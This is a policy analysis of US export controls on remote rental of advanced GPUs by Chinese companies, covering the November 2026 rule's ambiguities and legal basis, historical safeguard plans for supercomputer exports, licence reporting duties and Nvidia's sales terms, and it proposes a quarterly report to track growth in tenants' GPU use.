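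On the other hand, the bank can't choose what program the GPUs run or use them to train a model. It also has no fixed set of GPUs whose TPP anyone could add up, because each server handles queries from many customers at once. One could estimate how many GPUs the bank's queries keep busy, but the number would change every minute. A supplier with a few small Chinese customers is probably safe on any reading of the rule, but one that reserves 1,000 GPUs to run a model for a single Chinese customer probably isn't, whatever the contract calls the service.

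A similar question arises when a company outside China offers a Chinese developer's openly available model. The company supplies computing power to its own customers, and the developer gets none, so § 744.24 shouldn't apply merely because of where the model came from. If the company runs the model on the developer's behalf, for the developer's users, the computing is much more plausibly "for" the developer.

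BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows next. In BIS's view, these "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be large, because some of the Chinese companies that rent the most GPUs have very large recommender systems.

The exemption is also hard to police, because GPUs rented for recommendations can also train a language model. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s for recommendations and later moves 1,000 of them to a chatbot. The exemption no longer covers those 1,000, and they exceed the threshold by themselves, so the change needs a licence. The operator will see no change in the bill and perhaps little in the network traffic. A single model that both recommends videos and answers questions about them would be even harder to classify.

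The control covers only D:5 companies, so a French or Emirati developer can rent any number of GPUs without triggering § 744.24, provided that it isn't renting them for a D:5 company. In the earlier Emirates example, unless the foreign AI company has a D:5 parent, whether the 3,000-GPU lease needs a new licence still depends on the terms of the old one. A company that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, with no parent in China, also seems to be outside the control, although BIS could dispute where its real headquarters is.

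The rule probably doesn't cover data centres in the United States either, despite the words "wherever located". The licence requirement depends on an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which is a change within a foreign country. None of the three occurs when a Chinese company rents 2,000 GPUs in Texas that an American operator bought from an American seller. BIS may have been less worried about data centres that US officials can easily visit.

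### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Morrison Foerster reports that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that D:5 companies used remotely. If renting to those companies already needed a licence, some operators and exporters have been breaking the law for years and could face large penalties. Otherwise, BIS can act only on what happens from November 2026.

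One possible basis for the stricter view is BIS's description of the older headquarters requirement, which says that a licence was already necessary to export advanced chips "for entities" headquartered in D:5 countries. Chips that an operator buys specifically to serve one Chinese tenant are, in an ordinary sense, for that tenant. On this reading, the exporters in the INF Tech and ByteDance cases might have needed a licence, because the parties had the tenant in mind beforehand. The argument is much weaker for an operator that found a Chinese customer only after its GPUs had arrived.

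The evidence that these services were legal before the rule is stronger. BIS had said in published opinions since 2009 that selling computing power is not an export, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new rule as narrowing that position without entirely reversing it. BIS calls § 744.24 a "new control" and gives existing services 90 days to obtain a licence, which suggests that it did not consider them already illegal. An operator that relied on the published opinions has a good defence, though a weaker one if it ignored signs of military use.

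### Can BIS regulate remote use without a new law?

The doubt about the past also raises doubt about whether BIS has the authority to make the rule. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but does not mention remote access. If renting out a GPU is none of these, BIS can't regulate it just by renaming it.

BIS has a convincing reply for new shipments. The exporter is undoubtedly exporting a chip, and BIS has long required licences based on an item's intended use. Forbidding the export of GPUs for a data centre that will serve a Chinese AI company is similar in form to forbidding the export of a pump for a missile factory.

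For GPUs already abroad, BIS has to rely on the literal reading of its definition of an in-country transfer. That reading is in doubt because BIS's own guidance on reexports is narrower. The change-of-use clause is therefore the part most open to challenge, even though it matters most for drift.

Such a challenge would be difficult to bring, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the ordinary procedures for judicial review of federal agencies. An operator could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, most likely in its defence after BIS had penalised it, but few operators that depend on American chips will want to be the first to try.

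The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would remove much of the doubt. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS would no longer have to show that a rental is a kind of transfer. BIS could also regulate access to GPUs inside the United States, because the bill's test is whether the user and the item are in different places. The bill would not itself set a threshold or ban any rental, and BIS would still have to write the rules.

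People disagree about how much the bill's reference to cloud computing services would cover. The US government's standard definition of cloud computing, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes renting basic computing resources, renting a platform on which to build programs, and using finished software over the internet. Under that definition, BIS could in principle restrict a foreign engineer's use of an online design program as well as a Chinese company's lease of 2,000 GPUs. A definition limited to rented processors would reassure software companies, but it would also encourage operators to sell the same computing power as a "platform". The broad definition would be harder to evade, though companies would have to rely on BIS not to use its full authority.

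The bill does not appear to have passed the Senate by early December 2026. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a pending Senate bill on 17 November, which may be this one. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another vote in the House.

The rule is already in force, so the bill is less urgent than it was in January. But BIS can withdraw or weaken a rule on its own, and a clear statute would make the next version easier to defend. The Act would give BIS a power without requiring the agency to use it, so even if Congress passed it by a large majority, the threshold wouldn't be guaranteed to stay at 12 million TPP.

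### Lost customers and Chinese chips

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is milder than that, since Chinese companies may still rent up to the threshold without a licence and can apply for more. BIS has also been willing since January 2026 to consider licences for sending H200-class chips to China itself.

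The cloud industry's main objection is that the rule will reduce its business, but some of the pressure came before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Nvidia reportedly demanded in early November that data-centre customers earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. One reaction was "It will definitely hurt business". Yet that limit would have allowed an operator with 10,000 H100s to rent about 4,900 of them to Chinese companies at ordinary prices, more than six times the threshold in § 744.24.

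Sellers then became much stricter than the law. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), CNBC reported in late November that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in GPUs) if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. A neocloud that rents 20 GPUs to a Chinese retailer is far below 12 million TPP but could still lose its supply.

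A seller has understandable reasons to ban Chinese customers completely. It can't watch how a tenant's share grows after delivery, and a known Chinese customer is a warning sign that officials could later hold against it. Morales reports that Nvidia had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. A complete ban does little harm to the seller but hurts the neocloud and its small customers. BIS could reduce this overreaction by explaining how to add up TPP and what checks are enough.

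BIS says that the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The recommender exemption and the threshold fit that aim. An operator can also replace Chinese tenants with others if demand for GPUs is strong. That option is less reassuring for a company such as Aolani, whose planned growth in Malaysia depended on a single Chinese customer.

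The other objection is that Chinese companies will turn to Chinese chips. An operator in Malaysia could install processors outside US control and rent them to the same customers, and Chinese chipmakers would gain revenue and experience from the sales. The United States would have less influence over those data centres than when they ran on Nvidia's hardware. This objection is serious because § 744.24 has force only where people want chips that the EAR cover.

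How soon this might happen depends on whether Chinese chips are good enough and plentiful enough. The rentals before November 2026 suggest that they weren't a full substitute then. ByteDance probably wouldn't have arranged to use 36,000 B200s in another country if it could easily have bought equivalent chips at home, although price and familiar software may also have played a part. China's government was also encouraging domestic chips long before this rule, so the shift might still have happened without it, but later.

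## How earlier supercomputer licences limited use after delivery

In the 1980s and 1990s, US export licences for powerful computers restricted how some foreign buyers could use them after delivery. These buyers had to make commitments about who would use the machine, for what purposes, and how they would record its use. The commitments were usually set out in a security safeguard plan, which the ultimate consignee signed and officials made a condition of the licence. Several kinds of changes in use that GPU licences can fail to prohibit would have violated such a plan, although the government did little to check whether buyers complied.

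### What a safeguard plan required

In the late 1990s, officials could choose from 36 safeguard conditions in the EAR, including daily inspection of usage logs and quarterly audits by an independent consultant. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out a later, standard set of safeguards for "Tier 3" countries, a group that included China, India and Russia. BIS asked most commercial buyers only for a signed certification, but it could add any of the other safeguards if the user or the machine seemed riskier.

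Under the full plan, the buyer could use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved. The computer had to run software that limited and logged each person's use, and the buyer had to be able to produce two years of records. The buyer's security staff monitored the system around the clock, decided who could use it, inspected programs where necessary and removed any that broke the licence. US officials could visit at short notice to examine the programs and compare the logs with the approved uses.

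The buyer also needed permission for any "aggregation or upgrade" that raised the computer's performance. A similar condition in a GPU licence would apply when an operator connects its licensed chips to others it buys later. The general rules usually allow connecting chips this way.

Remote "computational access" also needed BIS's authorisation. BIS defined this as the ability to create, load or execute a program, and excluded entering data into an approved program, as in a banking transaction. Under that definition, a tenant training a model on rented GPUs clearly has computational access, but a bank that only queries a finished model probably does not. This distinction would help with a question that the November 2026 rule leaves open.

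### The Cray sale to India

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, published in December 1986, such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150 hours. The same machine could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. US officials worried that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, would obtain the technology, and that India would use the computer for defence, possibly against Pakistan.

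The United States and India spent a year deadlocked over safeguards for a supercomputer. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. The terms of their tentative agreement were secret, but observers widely believed the United States had dropped both demands. India had some bargaining power because it was also considering a Japanese machine.

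The United States also limited the computer's capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported in October 1987 that India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14. An Indian minister told the upper house of parliament that the two models used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). India therefore got the same technology in a smaller quantity, much as a GPU licence limits the number of chips.

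The computer went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, say it was under strict conditions and "direct us security till 1994". This is hard to reconcile with the reported concessions of 1986. The final agreement may have restored some American supervision, or that supervision may not have included running the machine or making surprise visits.

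The best public evidence of compliance comes from a complaint in the Times of India, which reported in 1992 that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to do "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited this report as proof that safeguards worked (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*), but it had an interest in saying so because it was trying to sell India another computer. The incident suggests that someone enforced the limits on users, at least against people who asked openly, but it can't show whether anyone ran a forbidden program without asking.

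The second sale, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after US officials had argued for two years about safeguards. By then India had built its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. India could use it in its nuclear programme without American conditions. A Cray official complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the fact that India had to build its own machine proved the policy right.

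American suppliers also upgraded machines after delivery. In 1994, IBM installed a computer capable of 1.4 billion operations a second at an Indian research institute, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. Two upgrades in 1997 raised its speed to 5.8 billion, about four times the original.

### Faster machines and looser controls

By the mid-1990s, buyers could get much of a supercomputer's power from ordinary processors working together. The Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, cited workstations with several processors, faster communications links and better software for dividing up a problem in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). It expected computers capable of 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS, the measure used at the time) to be widely available within two years.

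From January 1996, exporters could send computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users in Tier 3 countries without an individual licence. They still needed one for military users if the computer exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, but they had to determine for themselves whether a customer was civilian or military.

The government approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by GAO, the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole drop. But safeguard plans depended on licences, so fewer licences meant that fewer computers had any limit on their use beyond the general prohibitions.

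GAO also criticised the Stanford University study behind the change for offering no empirical evidence that these computers had become uncontrollable. But it took seriously the study's warning that a buyer could import a machine below the threshold and later add processors without the seller's knowledge. GAO suggested assessing each computer at the highest performance it could reach, or physically modifying it to prevent upgrades. However, when GAO asked government agencies for examples of buyers secretly upgrading American machines, they had none to offer.

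### The Sun server in Changsha

In 1997, US officials learned that a server from the Californian company Sun Microsystems had ended up at a military research institute in Changsha, China, that taught missile and rocket technology. The institute would have needed a US licence to buy the server, but Sun had sold it through a Hong Kong company that did not need one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* reports that the Hong Kong company resold it to a scientific institute near Beijing.

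China dismissed press reports of military diversion as "fabrication", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Denies Military Use of Supercomputers* (1997), but later cooperated in returning the server. The senior Commerce official for export controls said that existing safeguards had detected the diversion. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* disputed this, arguing that officials found out only because congressional committees had asked them to investigate.

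Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 in 2003 to settle this and other cases (BIS, *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports*, 2003). Eight of the 24 charges were for breaching conditions on other export licences, so BIS has penalised such breaches, at least when an exporter committed them. BIS also accused Sun of altering a certificate meant to verify the end user and submitting it in response to a subpoena.

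### Notice before shipping and a visit afterwards

Congress responded to the Sun case and to illegal shipments to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory by adding new duties to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. President Clinton signed the act in November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997).

The act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce and four other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery, whether or not it was exported under a licence, and explain to Congress any check it missed.

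The administration had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* said in response that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) showed that this figure was far too low, counting 938 notifications between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 16 a week.

The agencies let 828 of these exports go ahead and required licence applications for the other 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, all with safeguard plans, and denied six. It returned the remaining 79 without a decision, often because they lacked information such as who would have remote access. Nine of the 101 involved customers that had already received computers without a licence, so the notices let officials check users the exporters had already accepted.

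Commerce fell well short of checking every machine. The table shows GAO's figures for the act's first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China accounted for most of the gap. It had allowed no checks before an arrangement in June 1998, and 105 of the computers had shipped by then. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. In the other countries, Commerce checked about half of the computers.

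### What the inspectors could tell

Commerce reported that all 104 checks were favourable. A favourable result meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its licence or licence exception. Inspectors were also supposed to ask about upgrades and remote users. However, one unfinished check found signs that two computers had gone to a military user.

But inspectors can't tell what a computer has been used for by looking at it. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that a user could easily conceal how the computer was used, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Examining the machine's internal data could reveal more, but it would be costly and intrusive and would need specialists.

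The safeguard plans gave officials a right to much of that data, but they had stopped using it. Commerce told GAO that it might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. It had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's job. But an exporter that hoped to sell the same customer another machine had little reason to look hard for violations.

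GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found similar problems with dual-use licences for all kinds of items, not just computers. Commerce had completed checks on 428 of 7,680 licences for countries of concern, or about 6 per cent. Officials rated 62 of those checks favourable without having seen the item. Only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of their licence conditions, and nine said that officials had never asked about them. Commerce replied that GAO had overestimated the role of these checks in enforcing conditions, but it generally accepted the recommendations, including one to make exporters give end users the conditions in writing, as the EAR now require.

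Meanwhile, the controls covered fewer machines. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised the control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule in the Federal Register, removed the EAR's separate section on high-performance computers. The safeguard-plan requirement remained in BIS's instructions for licence applications as of August 2026.

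### From one supercomputer to a GPU cluster

Usage logs are easier to keep now than in 1996, when officials estimated that each log would take five minutes to complete and each monthly report 30 minutes. A cloud operator already has billing records, and its software can cap the number of GPUs a user gets. A licence could require the operator to keep these records and to get approval before giving a user more chips or connecting another cluster.

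Approving every user is harder at a cloud operator, which may gain and lose customers within hours, than at a weather centre, which knows its own staff. A licence could avoid most of this work by naming only the large tenants. An operator with 2,000 H100s can have at most two tenants above the November 2026 rule's threshold at the same time, because each would need at least 758 of them. Resellers would still have to disclose their own large customers.

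Of the earlier safeguards, inspecting the programs that users run is the least suited to exported GPUs. Security staff at a weather centre had a fair chance of telling a missile calculation from a forecast. But training a language model looks much the same whether the customer is a retailer or an army, and customers who rent GPUs want to keep their code and data secret. The standard plan also wouldn't have caught a permitted user who used better software to get more out of the same machine.

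The number of machines has also grown enormously. Commerce struggled to check 390 computers in a year, whereas Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips in less than three years, enough for 17,000 servers of eight chips each. But one visit to a data centre can cover thousands of GPUs, and officials would need to read only some of the tenants' logs. They would also need a licence or another rule that entitles them to ask for those logs.

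## Usage conditions and reporting duties in GPU licences

BIS can use a licence to give itself a right to usage records, limit who may use the GPUs and make the operator report changes. US officials have issued or proposed several instruments of this kind since 2024, but most require a lot of information before delivery and little afterwards. The table compares these instruments and a sales term that Nvidia has reportedly imposed on cloud companies.

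| Instrument | Who reports | What and how often | Drift it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for H200-class chips, January 2026 | Exporter, using the recipient's information | Remote users, KYC and security, before export | Little, unless someone corrects the application |
| Data Center Validated End User programme, 2024 | Operator | Stock, customers and use, twice a year | New tenants, changes of use, perhaps larger shares |
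| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025, never enforced | Large cloud companies | Where their computing power is | Moves between countries |
| Approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | The two approved companies | Unpublished | Unknown |
| KYC proposal, 2024, apparently never adopted | US cloud companies | Foreign customers' identities and large training runs | New tenants and very large jobs |
| Nvidia's 51 per cent term, November 2026 | Cloud companies, presumably to Nvidia | Chinese share of business, no known schedule | A general shift towards Chinese customers |

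### H200-class chips for China

The route that BIS opened in January 2026 for chips such as the H200 requires KYC checks and a list of remote users. The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and describe the physical security at the recipient's site. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

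If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify two further promises. The first is that the recipient and its tenants will not give prohibited parties, such as military users, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The second is that they will not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on the chips to an end user that the licence doesn't disclose, unless BIS authorises it.

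The promise about weights is unusual because it covers what the chips produce. If a tenant trains a model for a bank, the bank should be listed on the licence before it receives the weights. It is hard to see how this would work for a developer that publishes its weights, since nobody can list in advance everyone who will download them.

The applicant supplies all this information with the application or before the export, and the rule sets no date for another report. Suppose a Chinese cloud company lists ten tenants and later gives one of them five times as many chips. The list is still accurate because it contains names but not quantities. An eleventh tenant would make it inaccurate, and the general duty to correct statements to BIS might then apply. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it hasn't committed to a timetable.

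For each product, the rule also limits the combined TPP exported to China and Macau to half the TPP that customers in the United States have received since sales began. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, and one company could receive all of them. The limit rises with American sales, so it controls the balance between the two countries more than it restricts any user.

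These conditions may have had little practical effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that Beijing refused to let Chinese companies buy the H200 after the United States agreed to its sale.

### Data centres approved in advance

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed a much better source of information about how exported GPUs are later used. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allows approved data centres outside D:5 countries to receive advanced GPUs without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept continuing supervision.

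An applicant must normally list its current and potential customers and describe its security. It must also submit a plan stating how much compute each end use requires, which BIS can compare with later use. The host government must give assurances about the safe use of the technology, and the operator must agree to visits by US officials. BIS can add further conditions, including a ban on supplying computing power above a set threshold to companies or countries of concern.

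The operator then reports twice a year. The report for January to June is due on 15 July and the one for July to December on 15 January. Each report covers the stock of GPUs, when they arrived, who received them, how the operator is using its compute, who its customers are, and how each customer uses the compute. The operator must also report material changes promptly. Within the country, it may transfer GPUs only to another of its own approved sites.

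These reports would reveal a new tenant or a switch from one kind of work to another. They might not reveal that an existing tenant's share of the GPUs had grown, because the rule requires a "description" of each customer's use but doesn't specify that it include GPU counts or hours. An operator could describe a tenant as "training language models" in both January and July even if the tenant's allocation had risen from 200 GPUs to 1,000. The rule also doesn't require the reports to identify each customer's ultimate parent.

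Six months is also a long time in AI training. If a tenant leases 1,000 H100s on 1 July, the next regular report may not reach BIS until 15 January, 198 days later. At 40 per cent utilisation, the tenant would have performed about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations by then. BIS could learn of the lease sooner through the duty to report material changes, if the operator considers the larger lease material.

The programme was never meant to cover many operators. BIS expected it to produce ten applications.

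### National allocations and the Gulf approvals

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control where computing power accumulated. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination. Officials would have considered the destination, the amount of computing power and the recipient's security. Most countries outside a group of close allies would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) until the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

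Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could have avoided the national limits by obtaining a validated status. They would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. To show this, a company would have had to count its chips by country. The count would have changed if the company moved GPUs from Norway to Malaysia, but not if a tenant in Malaysia went from using 200 GPUs to 1,000.

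Companies never had to comply with the rule because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would rescind it. A year later, a legal summary on Mondaq still described enforcement as only paused.

The government turned instead to agreements with particular buyers. In November 2025, it approved exports to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a type of Nvidia Blackwell chip, if it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Even if each chip had only a B200's TPP of about 36,000, each company's allocation would total about 1.26 billion. A D:5 tenant would need 1 per cent of that to pass the threshold in § 744.24.

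The department hasn't published the requirements. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements when the department announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public. Officials have some reason to keep security measures secret, but publishing how often the companies report, and whether they report by tenant, wouldn't help a thief.

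In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, whose members qualify for more licence exceptions. However, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a system of approval for individual entities, so an unapproved operator, like the one in the earlier example of 4,000 GPUs, apparently still needs a licence. According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), the entities that no longer need one include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI.

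This could have weakened the reporting duties of November 2025. Licence conditions generally lapse when the same items could go to the same recipient without a licence, so G42's may have lapsed in July unless BIS carried them over into the new approval. BIS kept some leverage by making the approval temporary. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that the status of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The renewal date gives BIS an occasion to ask how the GPUs have been used.

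### Finding out who the tenants are

An operator can report its tenants accurately only if it knows who they are. The argument for requiring operators to identify their tenants draws heavily on Heim and Egan, who advised BIS on cloud access in December 2023. They argued that a government loses most of its control over a chip once it is sold, whereas a cloud company supplies computing power continuously. The cloud company can check its customers repeatedly, meter their use and cut them off.

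The contrast overstates the legal difference, because US rules and licence conditions still apply to a chip abroad. It fairly describes enforcement, since officials seldom know what has happened to a chip after delivery. Both halves of the argument apply to GPUs exported to a foreign cloud operator. BIS has given up physical control of the chips, but the operator can still cut off a tenant's access within minutes, and a licence condition can require the operator to use that power.

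Heim and Egan didn't want a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they feared would send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own chips. They proposed KYC checks for customers whose use passed 10²⁶ operations, and a ban at that level for companies on the Entity List. They also suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Their threshold would miss most of the drift in a medium-sized data centre. If one tenant ran all 2,000 H100s in the earlier example for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the level of the first warning.

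In January 2024, BIS proposed a KYC rule that an executive order of October 2023 had called for. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identities and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with cyberattacks, and ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The proposal wouldn't have covered a Malaysian company that owned its GPUs and rented them directly to customers.

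To trace ownership, the operator first obtains the registration documents and shareholder list of the company that signs the contract. If the main shareholder is another company, the operator does the same for that one, and continues until it reaches the ultimate parent. It then finds out where the parent is headquartered. The operator should also ask who appoints the directors and who pays the bills. Company filings can be misleading about this, as the Singapore police found when they investigated who controlled Megaspeed.

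A company's local address is little evidence of who owns it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia had Chinese ownership. This doesn't necessarily make them D:5 companies, because a Chinese investor may hold only a minority of the shares. Heim and Egan expected new US disclosure rules to make beneficial owners easier to identify, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from them.

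Resellers need a further rule. The operator can require each reseller to name any customer that gets more than a set number of GPUs, and to impose the same duty on any reseller further down the chain. If the reseller refuses, the operator can at least report that the user of those GPUs is unidentified.

### Nvidia's 51 per cent term

Sellers can impose terms faster than BIS can write a rule. In 2026, Nvidia reviewed its customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous buyers failed the first round, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Those that failed may reapply after making changes. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia reportedly sent inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

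In early November, Nvidia reportedly demanded that cloud companies do at least 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese customers. The demand was less formal than a written contract term. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, explains that it applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators would have to track how much of their business is Chinese.

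The accounts differ on what the percentage measures. Udinmwen calls it a revenue threshold, while Stan refers to a share of services. If it is revenue, the most that an operator can rent to Chinese companies is:

GPU-hours for Chinese companies = 0.49 × total revenue ÷ price per GPU-hour

This figure has no fixed maximum. If an operator that charges every customer the same rate grew from 2,000 H100s to 20,000, a single Chinese tenant could go from 980 GPUs to 9,800 without any change in the percentage.

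The operator could also earn its other revenue from a business other than GPU rental. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 2,000 GPUs bring in about $35 million a year. If the operator earned another $40 million from hosting websites for European companies, it could rent every GPU to one Chinese tenant and still earn only 47 per cent of its revenue from China. If Nvidia measured revenue over a full year, an operator without a hosting business could rent the whole data centre to a Chinese tenant for five months and to others for the remaining seven.

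Measuring the share in GPU-hours would stop the operator from using its hosting business in this way, but the tenant's allocation could still grow with the data centre. The term can also be too strict, since many small Chinese customers could together exceed 49 per cent. The term makes more sense as protection for Nvidia against buyers that exist mainly to serve China, and Nvidia can enforce it by refusing a buyer's next order.

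### A report that would catch drift

A better report would count GPUs and hours for each ultimate parent. The quarterly "drift report" outlined below combines elements from several sources, and no agency has adopted it. The inventory, customer list and site visits come from the Data Center Validated End User programme. The warning levels and beneficial-owner checks come from Heim and Egan, and the independence test for auditors comes from the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips. The duty to correct errors follows Part 764 of the EAR, and the unit of capacity comes from the November 2026 rule.

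BIS could require the report as a condition of an ordinary export licence or of a licence under § 744.24. It would be harder for BIS to impose this requirement on an operator that needed neither licence.

First, BIS and the operator agree on a baseline before delivery. It should state the number of GPUs, the expected uses (in more detail than "commercial cloud services") and the largest share that any one parent company will have.

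Second, the operator lists its GPUs by serial number and location, including those in storage or under repair. It also lists GPUs from other suppliers and any links to other data centres. Contract values can't reliably replace this count. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : des contrats chinois de 13,3 Md$ révélés* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia equipment, far more than the $4.6 billion of imports in Bloomberg's count. Both figures can be right, because a contract may cover equipment that hasn't arrived, but neither shows who is using which equipment.

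Third, the operator adds up the GPUs allocated to each ultimate parent company, including those that its subsidiaries rent or that it gets through resellers. The report should give the highest total reached during the quarter, because an average would hide a tenant that uses the whole data centre for a week.

Fourth, the operator states how many GPU-hours each parent used. BIS can then estimate computation as well as capacity, but not gains from better software.

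Fifth, the operator gives notice before a parent crosses a warning level. For D:5 companies, the 50 and 80 per cent levels could apply to the November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP, which would put the warnings at 379 and 607 H100s. The operator should send the notice when the customer asks for more GPUs, before supplying them. If the increase needs a licence, the operator must still wait for one.

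Sixth, the operator corrects errors within a fixed time, such as ten working days, and leaves the original figures visible. BIS should treat a prompt correction much more leniently than an error that an inspector finds, or operators will have a reason not to report their errors.

Finally, an outside auditor compares a sample of the figures with invoices, server records and reseller contracts. The January 2026 rule bars testing laboratories from having a financial stake in any party to the transaction, and the same restriction would be appropriate here. Auditors would still have a conflict of interest if the operator chose and paid them.

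Suppose the operator with 2,000 H100s is in Japan and has a licence with these conditions. In the second quarter, a tenant whose parent company is in Shanghai rents 200 GPUs for 30 days, which matches the baseline. In May, the tenant asks to rent 600 from 1 July. The operator notifies BIS because the request passes the first warning level. Also on 1 July, a reseller takes 400 GPUs for an unnamed customer. In October, after the operator has filed its third-quarter report, the reseller discloses that its customer is a subsidiary of the same Shanghai company.

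| Shanghai parent | Baseline | April–June | July–September, as filed | July–September, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most GPUs at one time | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Capacity, million TPP | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| GPU-hours | 144,000 | 144,000 | 1,324,800 | 2,208,000 |
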